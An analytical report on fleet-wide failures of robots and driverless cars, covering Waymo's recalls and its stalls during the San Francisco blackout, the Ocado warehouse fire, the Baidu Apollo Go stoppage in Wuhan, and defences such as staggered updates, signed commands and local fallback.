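Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a post on a car enthusiasts' site, reports that the filing covers 4,488 vehicles and lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. If these figures are right, Waymo had 11 incidents in 40 days, against at least 13 in 38 days in the spring. The two filings may not count incidents in the same way, and the fleet has grown, so the rate per mile may well have fallen. But an update meant to keep the cars out of construction zones had failed to do so. Waymo was still working on a remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

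### What repeated recalls show

The June recall was Waymo's sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and the company filed two more in November. Earlier recalls dealt with gates and chains, telephone poles, towed vehicles and, in May 2026, flooded roads. Auto Connected Car News' *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) suggests that Waymo finds its blind spots only after incidents on the road. Waymo sees the recalls as evidence that its safety process works, and a spokesperson called the latest ones "standard steps".

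The school-bus and construction-zone problems both returned after the fix. This is more useful evidence than the number of recalls, which cannot settle the question because a company that looked less carefully, or reported less, would have fewer recalls.

Containment and repair should also be judged separately. In May, Waymo took its cars off the freeways within a day of the Bay Area incidents, which kept them out of freeway construction zones whether or not anyone understood the cause. The repair later failed. With the school buses, Waymo relied on the repair alone and kept driving while children were boarding. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman says he thinks the December recall did not fully solve the problem and expects the investigators' final report to take 12 to 24 months. Restricting driving during school hours would have limited the risk during that uncertainty,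 but Waymo would have lost service in both commuting peaks.

Waymo's best reply is its overall safety record. It claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). It also claims twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). If those figures hold, taking the cars off the road could injure more people than it protects, because many passengers would travel in human-driven cars instead. Human drivers also commit nearly all of the thousands of school bus violations that the Austin district has recorded in a school year, according to School Bus Fleet (2026), although they drive far more miles in Austin than Waymo does.

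These are the company's own comparisons, and a good average over all driving can hide a particular danger. Waymo also stresses that none of the 24 school-bus violations led to a collision. At the 95% confidence level, that is compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12% per violation. The true risk is probably far lower, since the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus, but the lack of collisions alone does not show this. NASA's engineers were too reassured by the same kind of evidence. The record is a good reason to keep the fleet in service, but it is a weak argument against keeping the cars away from school buses for a few hours a day.

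### The Andover warehouse fire

A failure can also build up within a single night. The online grocer Ocado ran a warehouse in Andover, in the south of England, where robots travelled over the top of two storage grids and picked up groceries from below. Each grid was about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, with no access for people. In an ordinary warehouse, the aisles for forklift trucks also separate the racks, but the grid packed its stacks together. In Perrow's terms, the stacks were tightly coupled physically, because there were no gaps between them to slow a fire.

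At 01:41 on 5 February 2019, an electrical arc at a robot's charging point started a fire. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* reports that the fault set fire to a plastic lid on top of the robot. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs the next hour from Ocado's camera footage.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:41 | The fire starts. The air-sampling detectors do not pick it up. |
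| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire. Staff try to put it out themselves and do not call the fire service. |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers come on. Staff later turn them off for five minutes. |
| About 02:45 | Staff realise that the fire is still burning, turn the sprinklers back on and call the fire service. |

It took 34 minutes to detect the fire and about another 30 to decide to call for help. The insurer had designed the sprinklers to hold a fire in check until firefighters arrived, so they depended on an early call that nobody made. Staff turned the sprinklers off, and the fire grew significantly during the five minutes without water. The fire service doesn't explain why staff did this, but they may have thought the fire was out.

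By the time the firefighters arrived, the fire was deep inside a grid they could not enter. They had to cut holes in the roof to reach it, and more than 200 people fought it, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Foam, hoses and high-pressure lances all failed. The fire burned for four days, nearby residents had to leave their homes, and the building was a total loss. Ocado put the cost at £100 million and planned to cut 400 jobs.

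A later review, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), concluded that no action by the fire services could have saved the building, given how far the fire had already developed. That conclusion does not show what a call at 02:15 would have achieved. The review also gives the number of robots as over 1,000, while the first report gave it as over 500.

Andover also shows the limits of the three accounts. The layout fits Perrow's description, but nothing in the published findings shows that staff had grown used to small fires or that cost pressure had weakened the detectors, so citing the fire as a case of normalised deviance or drift is a guess. According to Logistics Manager's *Ocado fire caused by battery charger fault*, the company responded by removing the plastic lids, which had served no purpose, adding smoke detectors and planning heat sensors for the grid where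 the fire had started.

### Signs that operators can measure

To notice a build-up before it causes harm, an operator can start by counting near misses, such as a cart entering an empty walkway. If one stray cart in twenty hits a person, near misses provide about twenty times as much data as collisions. They are useful only if somebody records them, and the case of the Austin bus drivers who reported nothing suggests that cameras and automatic logs are more reliable than forms people have to fill in.

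Another sign is the number of interventions per hour, counting each time a person has to reset, stop or advise a robot. Suppose that 40 carts run for a total of 4,000 hours a week and need 8 resets, or 2 per 1,000 hours. A year later, 80 carts run for 8,000 hours a week and need 12 resets, or 1.5 per 1,000 hours. The carts have improved, but the staff have 50% more resets to handle, and if nobody has hired more people, they may start to reset carts without asking why. The operator therefore needs to track both the rate and the total. A falling rate can also mean that staff have stopped logging small cases. The total can also jump within minutes, as it did when Waymo cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco.

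Repeat faults after a fix are the most direct test of a repair, provided that the operator waits long enough. If the old fault would have produced *m* events on average in the time since the fix, the chance of seeing none, although the fix did nothing, is

**chance of a false all-clear = e⁻ᵐ**

If *m* is 3, the chance of seeing no violations after a fix that did nothing is about 5%. At the Austin rate of 1.5 violations a week, *m* reaches 3 after two school weeks. Ten school weeks without a violation would have been almost impossible if the fix had done nothing. Waymo's months without a citation are good evidence that something improved, as long as the number of citations reflects the number of violations. It may not, since the first known violation led to no citation.

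If a fault appears once in a million trips, a fleet making 500,000 trips a week has to run for six weeks without a recurrence before it has good evidence that a repair worked. A fleet making 5,000 trips a week would need more than eleven years. A small operator therefore cannot rely on road experience to check such a repair, and has to recreate the situation in a simulator or on a closed course before it lets the robots return to the place where they failed.

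## Shared software and networks that spread one fault to many robots

Waymo's cars all had the same school-bus fault, but each car made the mistake only when it met a stopped bus, so the failures were spread out over time. When robots all depend on the same faulty thing at the same moment, they fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, if a fleet cannot drive without a server, the whole fleet stops when the server does.

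### Independent and shared failures

Suppose a city has 100 driverless cars, and each breaks down on one evening in 1,000, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 break down on the same evening is

**(1/1,000)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻³⁰⁰**

which is zero for any practical purpose. Even two breakdowns on the same evening happen only about once in seven months, so a small recovery crew can cope. Now suppose that the cars themselves never break down, but all of them depend on one server that fails on one evening in 1,000. All 100 cars then stop together about once every three years.

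Both fleets average one stopped car every ten evenings, so a company that publishes breakdowns per car would report the same figure for either. However, the first fleet occasionally needs a tow truck, while the second needs a plan for clearing 100 cars off the roads in one night.

Real fleets have both kinds of failure. Reliability engineers describe the mixture with a number, β, which is the share of a machine's failures that come from a shared cause:

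**chance that all fail together ≈ β × chance that one fails**

If β is 10%, cars that each fail on one evening in 1,000 will all fail together on one evening in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. An operator with 20 such cities, each with its own server, would see a city-wide failure about every 16 months. The method's weak point is the estimate of β. A young fleet may not have had any shared failures, so its engineers have to estimate β from other industries or from a list of what the robots have in common.

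Correlated failure also occurs in conventional transport, where a fault in a signalling centre can stop every train on a line. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing it as a risk with no analogue there. But railways have had a long time to practise for such faults, and a stopped train stays on its own track, while a stopped car is an obstacle for everyone else on the road.

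### What the robots in a fleet share

| Shared dependency | How one fault can reach many robots |
|---|---|
| Cloud service | A server stops answering, and every robot that needs its reply waits. |
| Map | Someone marks a closed bridge as open, and every robot with a route across it drives up to the barrier. |
| Software update | A new version crashes when it starts, and every robot that installs it overnight is out of service in the morning. |
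| Mobile network | The masts in a district lose power, and every robot there loses its link. |
| Credentials | A digital certificate expires at midnight, and from then on no robot accepts the operator's commands. |

These dependencies can also fail together. When a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 put out the traffic lights, Waymo's cars sent remote staff so many confirmation requests that many cars got stuck, and the mobile network was down too, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026). Traffic lights and mobile networks run on the same electricity supply, so the chance of losing both was close to the chance of a long power cut. Multiplying their separate probabilities, as if the failures were independent, would have given a much lower figure.

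### The night of 31 March in Wuhan

The largest known failure of this kind on public roads involved Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of its cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes some cars standing in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

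One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that the app kept showing his trip as active, and that it took about half an hour for an automated message in the car to cite a "network issue". HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓*, which calls him only Mr Lu, adds that his calls from the back-seat screen kept cutting out. The doors would open, but he stayed inside because lorries were passing on both sides. Some time after 10 p.m. the car drove itself to the edge of the road, and he was able to leave at about 11, when the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived.

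HK01 reports that he was stuck for nearly two hours before the car moved, which would mean the car stopped about half an hour before anyone called the police. Wang says the whole journey took nearly two hours, so the car may have stopped later. Nobody has published when Baidu's staff noticed the problem.

Other passengers had mixed success getting help. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that one waited ten minutes for staff, though the screen had shown a five-minute wait, then pressed the car's SOS button and reached an agent within seconds. Another called the customer line more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). HK01 also reports that a woman got off an elevated road only because a traffic officer happened to pass.

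These rescues failed the timing condition because they came far too late to prevent a crash. A driver travelling at 80 kilometres per hour who first sees a stationary car from 100 metres away reaches it in 4.5 seconds. Only the taxi's stopping place could have protected that driver, and the taxi's system had selected that place, or failed to select one, before any person was involved.

### What is confirmed and what the press has claimed

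The firmest source is the police statement of 1 April, which gives a "system failure" as the preliminary finding and says that passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt. The count of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

Some minor collisions probably happened, but the reports conflict. Wang mentions videos of Apollo Go cars that other vehicles had hit from behind, and The Next Web describes a clip that seems to show a crash on a highway. The Spanish news agency EFE, in Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), says there were no accidents. The police ruled out injuries but, in the parts of their statement quoted by the press, did not mention collisions.

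The public still doesn't know the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University who was reasoning from the outside, told Wang that so many cars stopping at once suggested a breakdown in communication with the backend system more than a fault in the driving software. By July, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact that the cars had stopped where they were because they had lost contact with the cloud, but it gave no source. HK01 quoted an unnamed industry insider who thought the cars had run into something unexpected and triggered a safety self-check.

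Two details fit the communication theory without proving it. Baidu's customer service told passengers that the trouble was with the network, although a call-centre agent may not have known. Lu's car also eventually drove to the edge of the road, so its motor, brakes and steering worked, and it may have stayed where it was until then because it had not received a message. Wang says that the car moved only after the SOS system responded.

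Roughly a tenth to a quarter of Apollo Go's fleet in Wuhan stopped. The Next Web puts the fleet at more than 1,000 cars, whereas 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives about 400. If every car depended on one server and it failed completely, every car on the road should have stopped. Most of the fleet may have been parked that evening. Otherwise, the fault reached only some of the cars on the road, such as those connected to one of several servers or those that needed a response during the failure.

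The insider's account also raises the question of whether the cars malfunctioned at all. A single car that loses its link and stops with its hazard lights on has arguably done what its designers intended, and other drivers can steer around it. Zhu replies that the cars should have pulled over to the roadside. His standard is better for a fleet, because a stop that would have seemed a small nuisance to designers testing one car at a time blocked main roads across a city when 100 cars followed the same rule.

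### The permit halt and the return to service

Baidu's Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April. Early that month, three national bodies, including the industry ministry, met officials from cities with driverless taxis and told them to carry out safety reviews. On 29 April, Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, which need no driver within a set area. Companies could not add cars, start new trials or enter more cities. Existing services could continue, and Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said that theirs were running normally, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. The halt limited how large the next failure could be, but cars already on the road outside Wuhan could keep operating.

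The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify it at the time. Bloomberg's sources later said the review had ended in late June and permits were gradually resuming. Momenta received one of the first of these permits, for trials in Shenzhen, according to Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, contrasts China with the United States, which has no federal law on the safety of autonomous vehicles. This slightly overstates the difference, since American regulators can still demand recalls and California barred Waymo from its freeways within days of an incident.

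In Wuhan, the cars sat in car parks under sunshades through the spring. Residents saw some of them driving again from early July, a few with safety drivers inside, and by 3 August passengers could book them in three districts. In early September, FintecDaily found that rides were available mainly on quieter suburban roads, and that in one district people could place an order but no car came. An official at the city's transport bureau had promised in April that the findings would be public. Five months later, neither the findings nor an explanation from Baidu had appeared.

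In November, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, put Apollo Go's safety record at about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Even if that is true, the figure may be of little use in judging the Wuhan failure, because a failure that stops 100 cars and injures nobody does not raise the injury rate.

China's new safety standard deals with the problem more directly. According to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, the draft that officials completed in June allows remote assistance but does not let the driving system depend on it. If communication fails, the car must stop safely using its own equipment. The industry ministry published the final standard in August. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that it is mandatory, takes effect on 1 July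 2027 and sets requirements for when and how a car makes such a stop. A Baidu subsidiary helped draft it. The standard's effect will depend largely on whether inspectors accept a stop in a traffic lane as safe and whether they test many cars at once.

### A network that commands every robot

As far as anyone knows, the fleet in Wuhan stopped by accident, but someone could also stop a fleet on purpose. A robot cannot tell who is giving it an order. Its software carries out any message that has the right form and credentials. If an operator can steer, update or stop 1,000 robots from one desk, so can a former employee whose password is still valid, or a government that can compel the company to do it.

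In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw was in the short-range wireless connection that owners use to set up the robots. Someone within range could take full control of one robot, which could then take over others nearby without further human help. The researchers showed that this was possible but did not report an actual attack. They said Unitree had stopped answering them before they went public. Soon afterwards, the company said it had fixed most of the problems.

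A takeover that spreads directly from robot to robot does not need a central server, so shutting down the manufacturer's servers would not stop it. Suppose one robot in a warehouse of 100 is hijacked, and the number of hijacked robots doubles every ten minutes. After an hour there are 64, and about ten minutes later all 100 are hijacked. If staff take an hour to decide that these are not ordinary malfunctions, they can protect at most the remaining 36.

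In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller and discovered that he had access to about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, including their cameras and the floor plans of their owners' homes. DJI's central servers had recognised him as a customer but had not limited his access to his own vacuum. DJI said it had already found the flaw in late January, and it fixed it with two updates in February.

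A hijacked vacuum can spy on people but can hardly injure anyone. The same mistake on a server that commands humanoids or cars would be far more dangerous. But DJI's central connection to its vacuums also let it repair thousands of them within days, without owners having to do anything. If the company had permanently cut that connection, the next flaw would have stayed in each vacuum until its owner installed a fix by hand, which many owners would never do.

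### The remote off switch as a risk

A remote off switch is the most concentrated form of this power, because it exists to disable robots that someone else is relying on. Anyone who can replace a machine's software or change its battery settings can also stop it, even if that access isn't called an off switch.

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, studied the external connections of two electric buses, one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. It tested them inside a mountain, where the rock blocked outside signals. Yutong had remote access to its bus for updates and diagnostics, including to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air.

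The buses had human drivers, so they were not deployed robots. Ruter found a remote capability but no sign that Yutong had misused it or meant to, and Yutong said that it used the data for maintenance and followed the law. The finding has little to do with China in particular, because any manufacturer that updates vehicles over the air has similar power. A Norwegian city may just worry less about a Dutch company than a Chinese one. Someone who broke into the manufacturer's servers could also send a stop command, and the effect on passengers would be the same.

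An off switch is worth having only if, over the years,

**times needed × harm prevented > times wrongly used × harm of a wrongful stop**

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet needs the switch once in 20 years and that using it prevents ten serious injuries. In the same period, errors or intruders trigger it four times. If each wrongful stop causes one serious injury, as it might with cars in traffic, the switch prevents ten injuries and causes four. If each causes five, as it might with drones over a city, the switch causes 20 injuries, twice as many as it prevents. The result depends heavily on whether the command puts the robots in a safe state. A command that makes cars leave the road at the next opportunity is much less useful to an attacker than one that cuts their motors, but nearly as useful to an operator who has a few minutes.

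An ordinary remote off switch fails when the network is down because the stop command never arrives. A watchdog timer that stops a robot when it loses contact works even if an attacker has destroyed the control centre. But it also turns every network failure into a fleet-wide stop, and anyone who can jam the signal can stop the robots without a password. If the lost-link explanation for Wuhan is right, the cars there behaved roughly as if they had such a timer.

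### Defences and what they cost

**Staggered updates.** An operator can install new software on a few robots first and watch for faults before updating the rest. For example, suppose a fault stops a car once in 100 days of driving, in a fleet of 1,000. If ten cars run the new version for a week, there is about an even chance that the fault appears. If 100 cars then run it for another week, the fault is almost certain to appear, while the other 900 still have the old version. The drawback is that an urgent repair released the same way also takes two weeks to reach those 900. Staggering does not help against a fault triggered by a particular date, because every car that has the software by then will fail on the same day.

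In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once rather than in stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. If a fleet of robots failed the same way, technicians would have to visit each one, including any that had stopped in traffic.

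Suppose the 1,000 cars use four regional servers instead of one, and each server fails on one evening in 1,000. Some server then fails on about one evening in 250, but it stops only 250 cars. The average number of stopped cars stays the same, while an evening when all 1,000 stop becomes far less likely. Separate servers also make it easier to isolate part of a fleet. However, the operator pays for four sets of equipment and has more small failures to handle. If all four servers run the same program, a fault in it can bring them all down together, so they give less protection than the arithmetic suggests.

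**Signed commands.** The operator can attach a digital signature to each command, which the robot checks before it acts. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, and a time stamp keeps an intruder from recording a stop command and sending it again later. The operator can require signatures from two people for commands to the whole fleet, but any time spent finding the second person adds to the command time. A lost key or an expired certificate can also lock the operator out during an emergency. Signatures don't protect against the legitimate holder of the key, which was the concern in Oslo. In response, Ruter considered delaying incoming signals so that its staff could inspect an update before it reached a bus.

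**Local fallback** lets a robot reach a safe state with its own sensors, maps and computer when the network fails. It is the most important defence against a failure like the one in Wuhan, and the Chinese standard requires it. It costs more per robot, because each has to carry equipment and maps that a server could otherwise provide. It will not always work, for example on an elevated road with no hard shoulder. If nine cars in ten find a place off the road, a failure that affects 100 cars still leaves ten in traffic, which a recovery crew might clear in an evening.

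Local fallback also works against the remote off switch, because nobody can remotely stop a car that keeps driving while its network is down. The designer has to set a limit. For example, a car without a link may drive for at most five minutes, only along its existing route, and only to find a place to stop. A 30-second limit would again leave many cars stopped in traffic lanes, while with a one-hour limit, an attacker who had hijacked the cars could cut the link and prevent the operator from intervening for an hour.

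## Remote support that is overwhelmed when many robots need help at once

A driverless car can also stop in traffic while its network connection works normally, because the remote worker who would advise it is busy with other cars. This hardly matters on most days, since few cars need help at once. But on 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and so many of Waymo's cars sent requests for help that they blocked streets while they waited.

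### What a remote assistant does

Motional, an American developer of driverless cars, described the usual sequence for remote assistance in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. When a car meets something it cannot interpret, such as unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends the assistance centre a description of the situation and a proposed plan. An assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car checks its surroundings again and proceeds only if it determines that the manoeuvre is safe. If the assistant cannot solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone out to it.

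Waymo's remote assistants answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car can reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Because the same people serve every city, a surge of requests in one can lengthen the wait in the others. Only some of the assistants, a special US team that deals with crashes and emergency services, can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

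When many cars need help at once, the wait for a free assistant matters far more than where the assistant sits, though critics have concentrated on location because about half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a message takes 250 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and an assistant abroad, compared with 150 within the United States. The extra 100 milliseconds could matter if a car is moving and the assistant sees an outdated picture, but they are negligible if the car has to wait ten minutes for an assistant.

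How often the cars request help matters more in a surge, but all seven companies refused to give the senator that figure. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, because its cars can now get around most of them. But an operator whose cars request less help on ordinary days can manage with fewer assistants per car, which leaves it with fewer in reserve when requests surge.

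### Staffing for an ordinary day

Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 assistants each need 30 seconds to handle a request. Together they can answer 140 a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send 20 a minute on average, so about ten assistants are busy and 60 are idle. If the cars send requests independently of one another, a minute with 40 or more requests occurs only about once in two weeks. A manager who studied a year of these records could reasonably conclude that 70 assistants were too many.

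A blackout makes the requests depend on a shared cause, and the records from ordinary days are then no guide. Suppose that 200 requests arrive every minute. The queue grows according to

**backlog = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes**

and a car that joins it must wait for

**wait = backlog ÷ answers per minute**

After half an hour, 60 × 30 = 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 13 minutes for an assistant. After an hour, the wait is about 26 minutes. The wait grows because unanswered requests accumulate, even though the assistants work as quickly as ever and demand exceeds their capacity by less than half. Even if requests fall back to 20 a minute after the first half hour, the assistants need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

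The example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, which is realistic only for a very large fleet. A car waiting for an answer does not reach the next intersection, so it sends no new request. In a fleet of 1,000 cars with one open request each, the backlog could never reach 1,800. It would level off earlier because most of the cars would already be stuck.

An operator can prevent this backlog by having 100 assistants on duty, although 90 of them would be idle at any given moment on an ordinary day. Cutting the time per request from 30 seconds to 21, or having the cars handle 30% of the situations without asking, would work equally well. Small improvements in either therefore make a big difference near the limit, and they cost less than a large reserve of staff.

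### The blackout of 20 December 2025

The power cut began with a fire at a PG&E substation. It affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that choice. Waymo said in a 23 December blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that the outage caused a concentrated spike in these requests and then a backlog.

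Most of the exact times come from text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the messages, and its report appears in Mass Transit as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday afternoon | The substation catches fire and traffic signals go dark. Waymo's cars send confirmation requests, and many stop while they wait. |
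| 4:00 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city. |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts Mawakana that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. |
| 6:00 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana writes that the places he named are clear, and that all cars have pulled over or are returning to base. |
| Saturday night | Waymo brings its cars back to the depots in waves. Roadside staff and tow trucks fetch those that cannot return by themselves. |
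| Sunday afternoon | Waymo resumes service. |

Lurie sent five texts in three hours, naming blocked places from Chinatown to the Inner Sunset. Mawakana answered the early ones with a thumbs-up. At 8:24 p.m. she said that her teams had cleared the places before 7 p.m. and had meant to tell him. Lurie may have learned this sooner, since the two had spoken by phone by then. He later said that he had called to ask Waymo to take its cars off the road immediately and that the company did so. Waymo suspended service 14 minutes after his first text, but it is unclear whether his request prompted the suspension because the Chronicle's report does not give the time of the call.

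At least three cars directly held up emergency services, according to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The crew going to the substation lost only a few minutes, but the case shows how a disruption can prolong itself, because a car that had stopped due to the blackout delayed the firefighters responding to the fire that caused it.

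City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on its hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Fast Company later found in hundreds of pages of public documents that dispatchers had called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, according to a summary by the Ukrainian site GSMinfo. If the 53-minute hold is part of that total, the other 30 calls averaged about four minutes each. Calls to 911 rose by 40% that day, and a dispatcher waiting for Waymo had less time to answer them.

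### How many cars stopped

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Frances Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. KQED and SFCTA both describe this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is almost certainly a mistake, because Waymo had only 800 to 1,000 cars in the city, according to Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*. The figure must count stoppages, so a car that got stuck at three intersections is counted three times. That averages about two stoppages per car, or more if part of the fleet was parked.

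Waymo stresses that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That figure alone makes the cars' performance look better than it was, because there was also roughly one long stop for every four or five crossings. This ratio overstates how often a car was waiting for an assistant, since some of the stops were probably due to the heavy traffic, which also held up human drivers.

Most of the stopped cars got moving again without anyone coming to them. KQED reports that Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had to move two more, while SFCTA gives a total of at least 63. By either count, someone had to move the car in person in about one stoppage in 25. Few towing companies could collect 60 cars at short notice during a blackout, and the crews had to get through the same traffic.

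### Cars that block other cars

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who specialises in automated driving, points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He thinks clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars before others. That is difficult if the operator's system treats each car as a separate case. Suppose four cars stand in a line and the front car was the last to request help. If the assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, they will first answer three cars that cannot move, and those cars may have to request help again later. Answering the front car first would free the whole line.

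The blocking also adds to the number of stalled cars. If each one causes *r* further stalls on average, an initial 100 cause 100 × *r* more, which in turn cause 100 × *r*², and so on. The sum is

**total stalls = initial stalls ÷ (1 − r)**

With *r* at 0.5, 100 initial stalls become 200, and with *r* at 0.9, they become 1,000. Once *r* reaches 1, every stall leads to at least one more and the formula no longer gives a limit. The jam then grows until it catches every robotaxi in the area or somebody clears the streets.

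*r* also depends on the length of the queue, because a car that waits longer in the road blocks more cars. Suppose that a stopped car blocks one more robotaxi every 20 minutes. When the wait for an assistant is 13 minutes, as in the earlier example, *r* is 0.65 and 100 initial stalls become about 286. At 18 minutes, they become 1,000. The wait in that example reaches 20 minutes about 47 minutes after the surge begins. At that point *r* reaches 1 and the assistants can no longer catch up. In practice this would happen sooner, because the blocked cars also send requests and lengthen the queue. For much of the time before then, the problem would look manageable to the operator.

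Outsiders cannot calculate *r* for San Francisco because they do not know how long the cars stood still. Waymo declined to tell the city. Hatlestad (2026), a climate campaigner, complains in the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo also redacts the length of stoppages from its reports to a state regulator.

### A fault in the cars or in the management

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many robotaxis needing help at once. He also thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

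Waymo emphasizes the scale of the outage more, but its own account largely supports Koopman. It said that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it first deployed its cars, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to its current scale. Because its fleet grew gradually, Waymo could have made this change before the blackout. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and told the Chronicle that the jams would have cleared if the cars had been allowed to go without the extra check.

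His remedy would have kept traffic moving, but the check is meant to prevent collisions. A dark intersection is dangerous when human drivers fail to take turns, and a collision there could injure people, whereas a waiting car usually only delays them. The check can also introduce errors. In the school-bus case of January 2026, the car had stopped correctly, but the assistant's wrong answer sent it past the bus. It could therefore be reasonable to drop the confirmation in situations that the software handles well, but Waymo would need evidence from many dark signals to know which situations those are.

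Smith considered two other explanations before Waymo published its own. The wireless network might have failed completely, or the cars might have rejected everything the assistants suggested. A complete network failure is hard to reconcile with Waymo's statement that it directed the fleet to pull over and return, since the cars must have received those instructions. But parts of the mobile network did fail that day, and a poor connection would have made each request take longer. Smith also suggested that operators may be bad at sorting and assigning requests once there are too many, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. This fits the backlog Waymo later described, but the company has not published enough to confirm it.

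Software and management are also less distinct than Koopman's phrase implies. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars would seek a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road, if they could not reach an assistant in time. A car in a long queue for help still has its connection, so a fallback that starts only when the connection breaks would never run. An engineer could close this gap by adding a timer to the request, so that the car leaves the intersection and parks if nobody has answered after, for instance, a minute. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not count as level 4, because it still depends on a person to reach a safe place.

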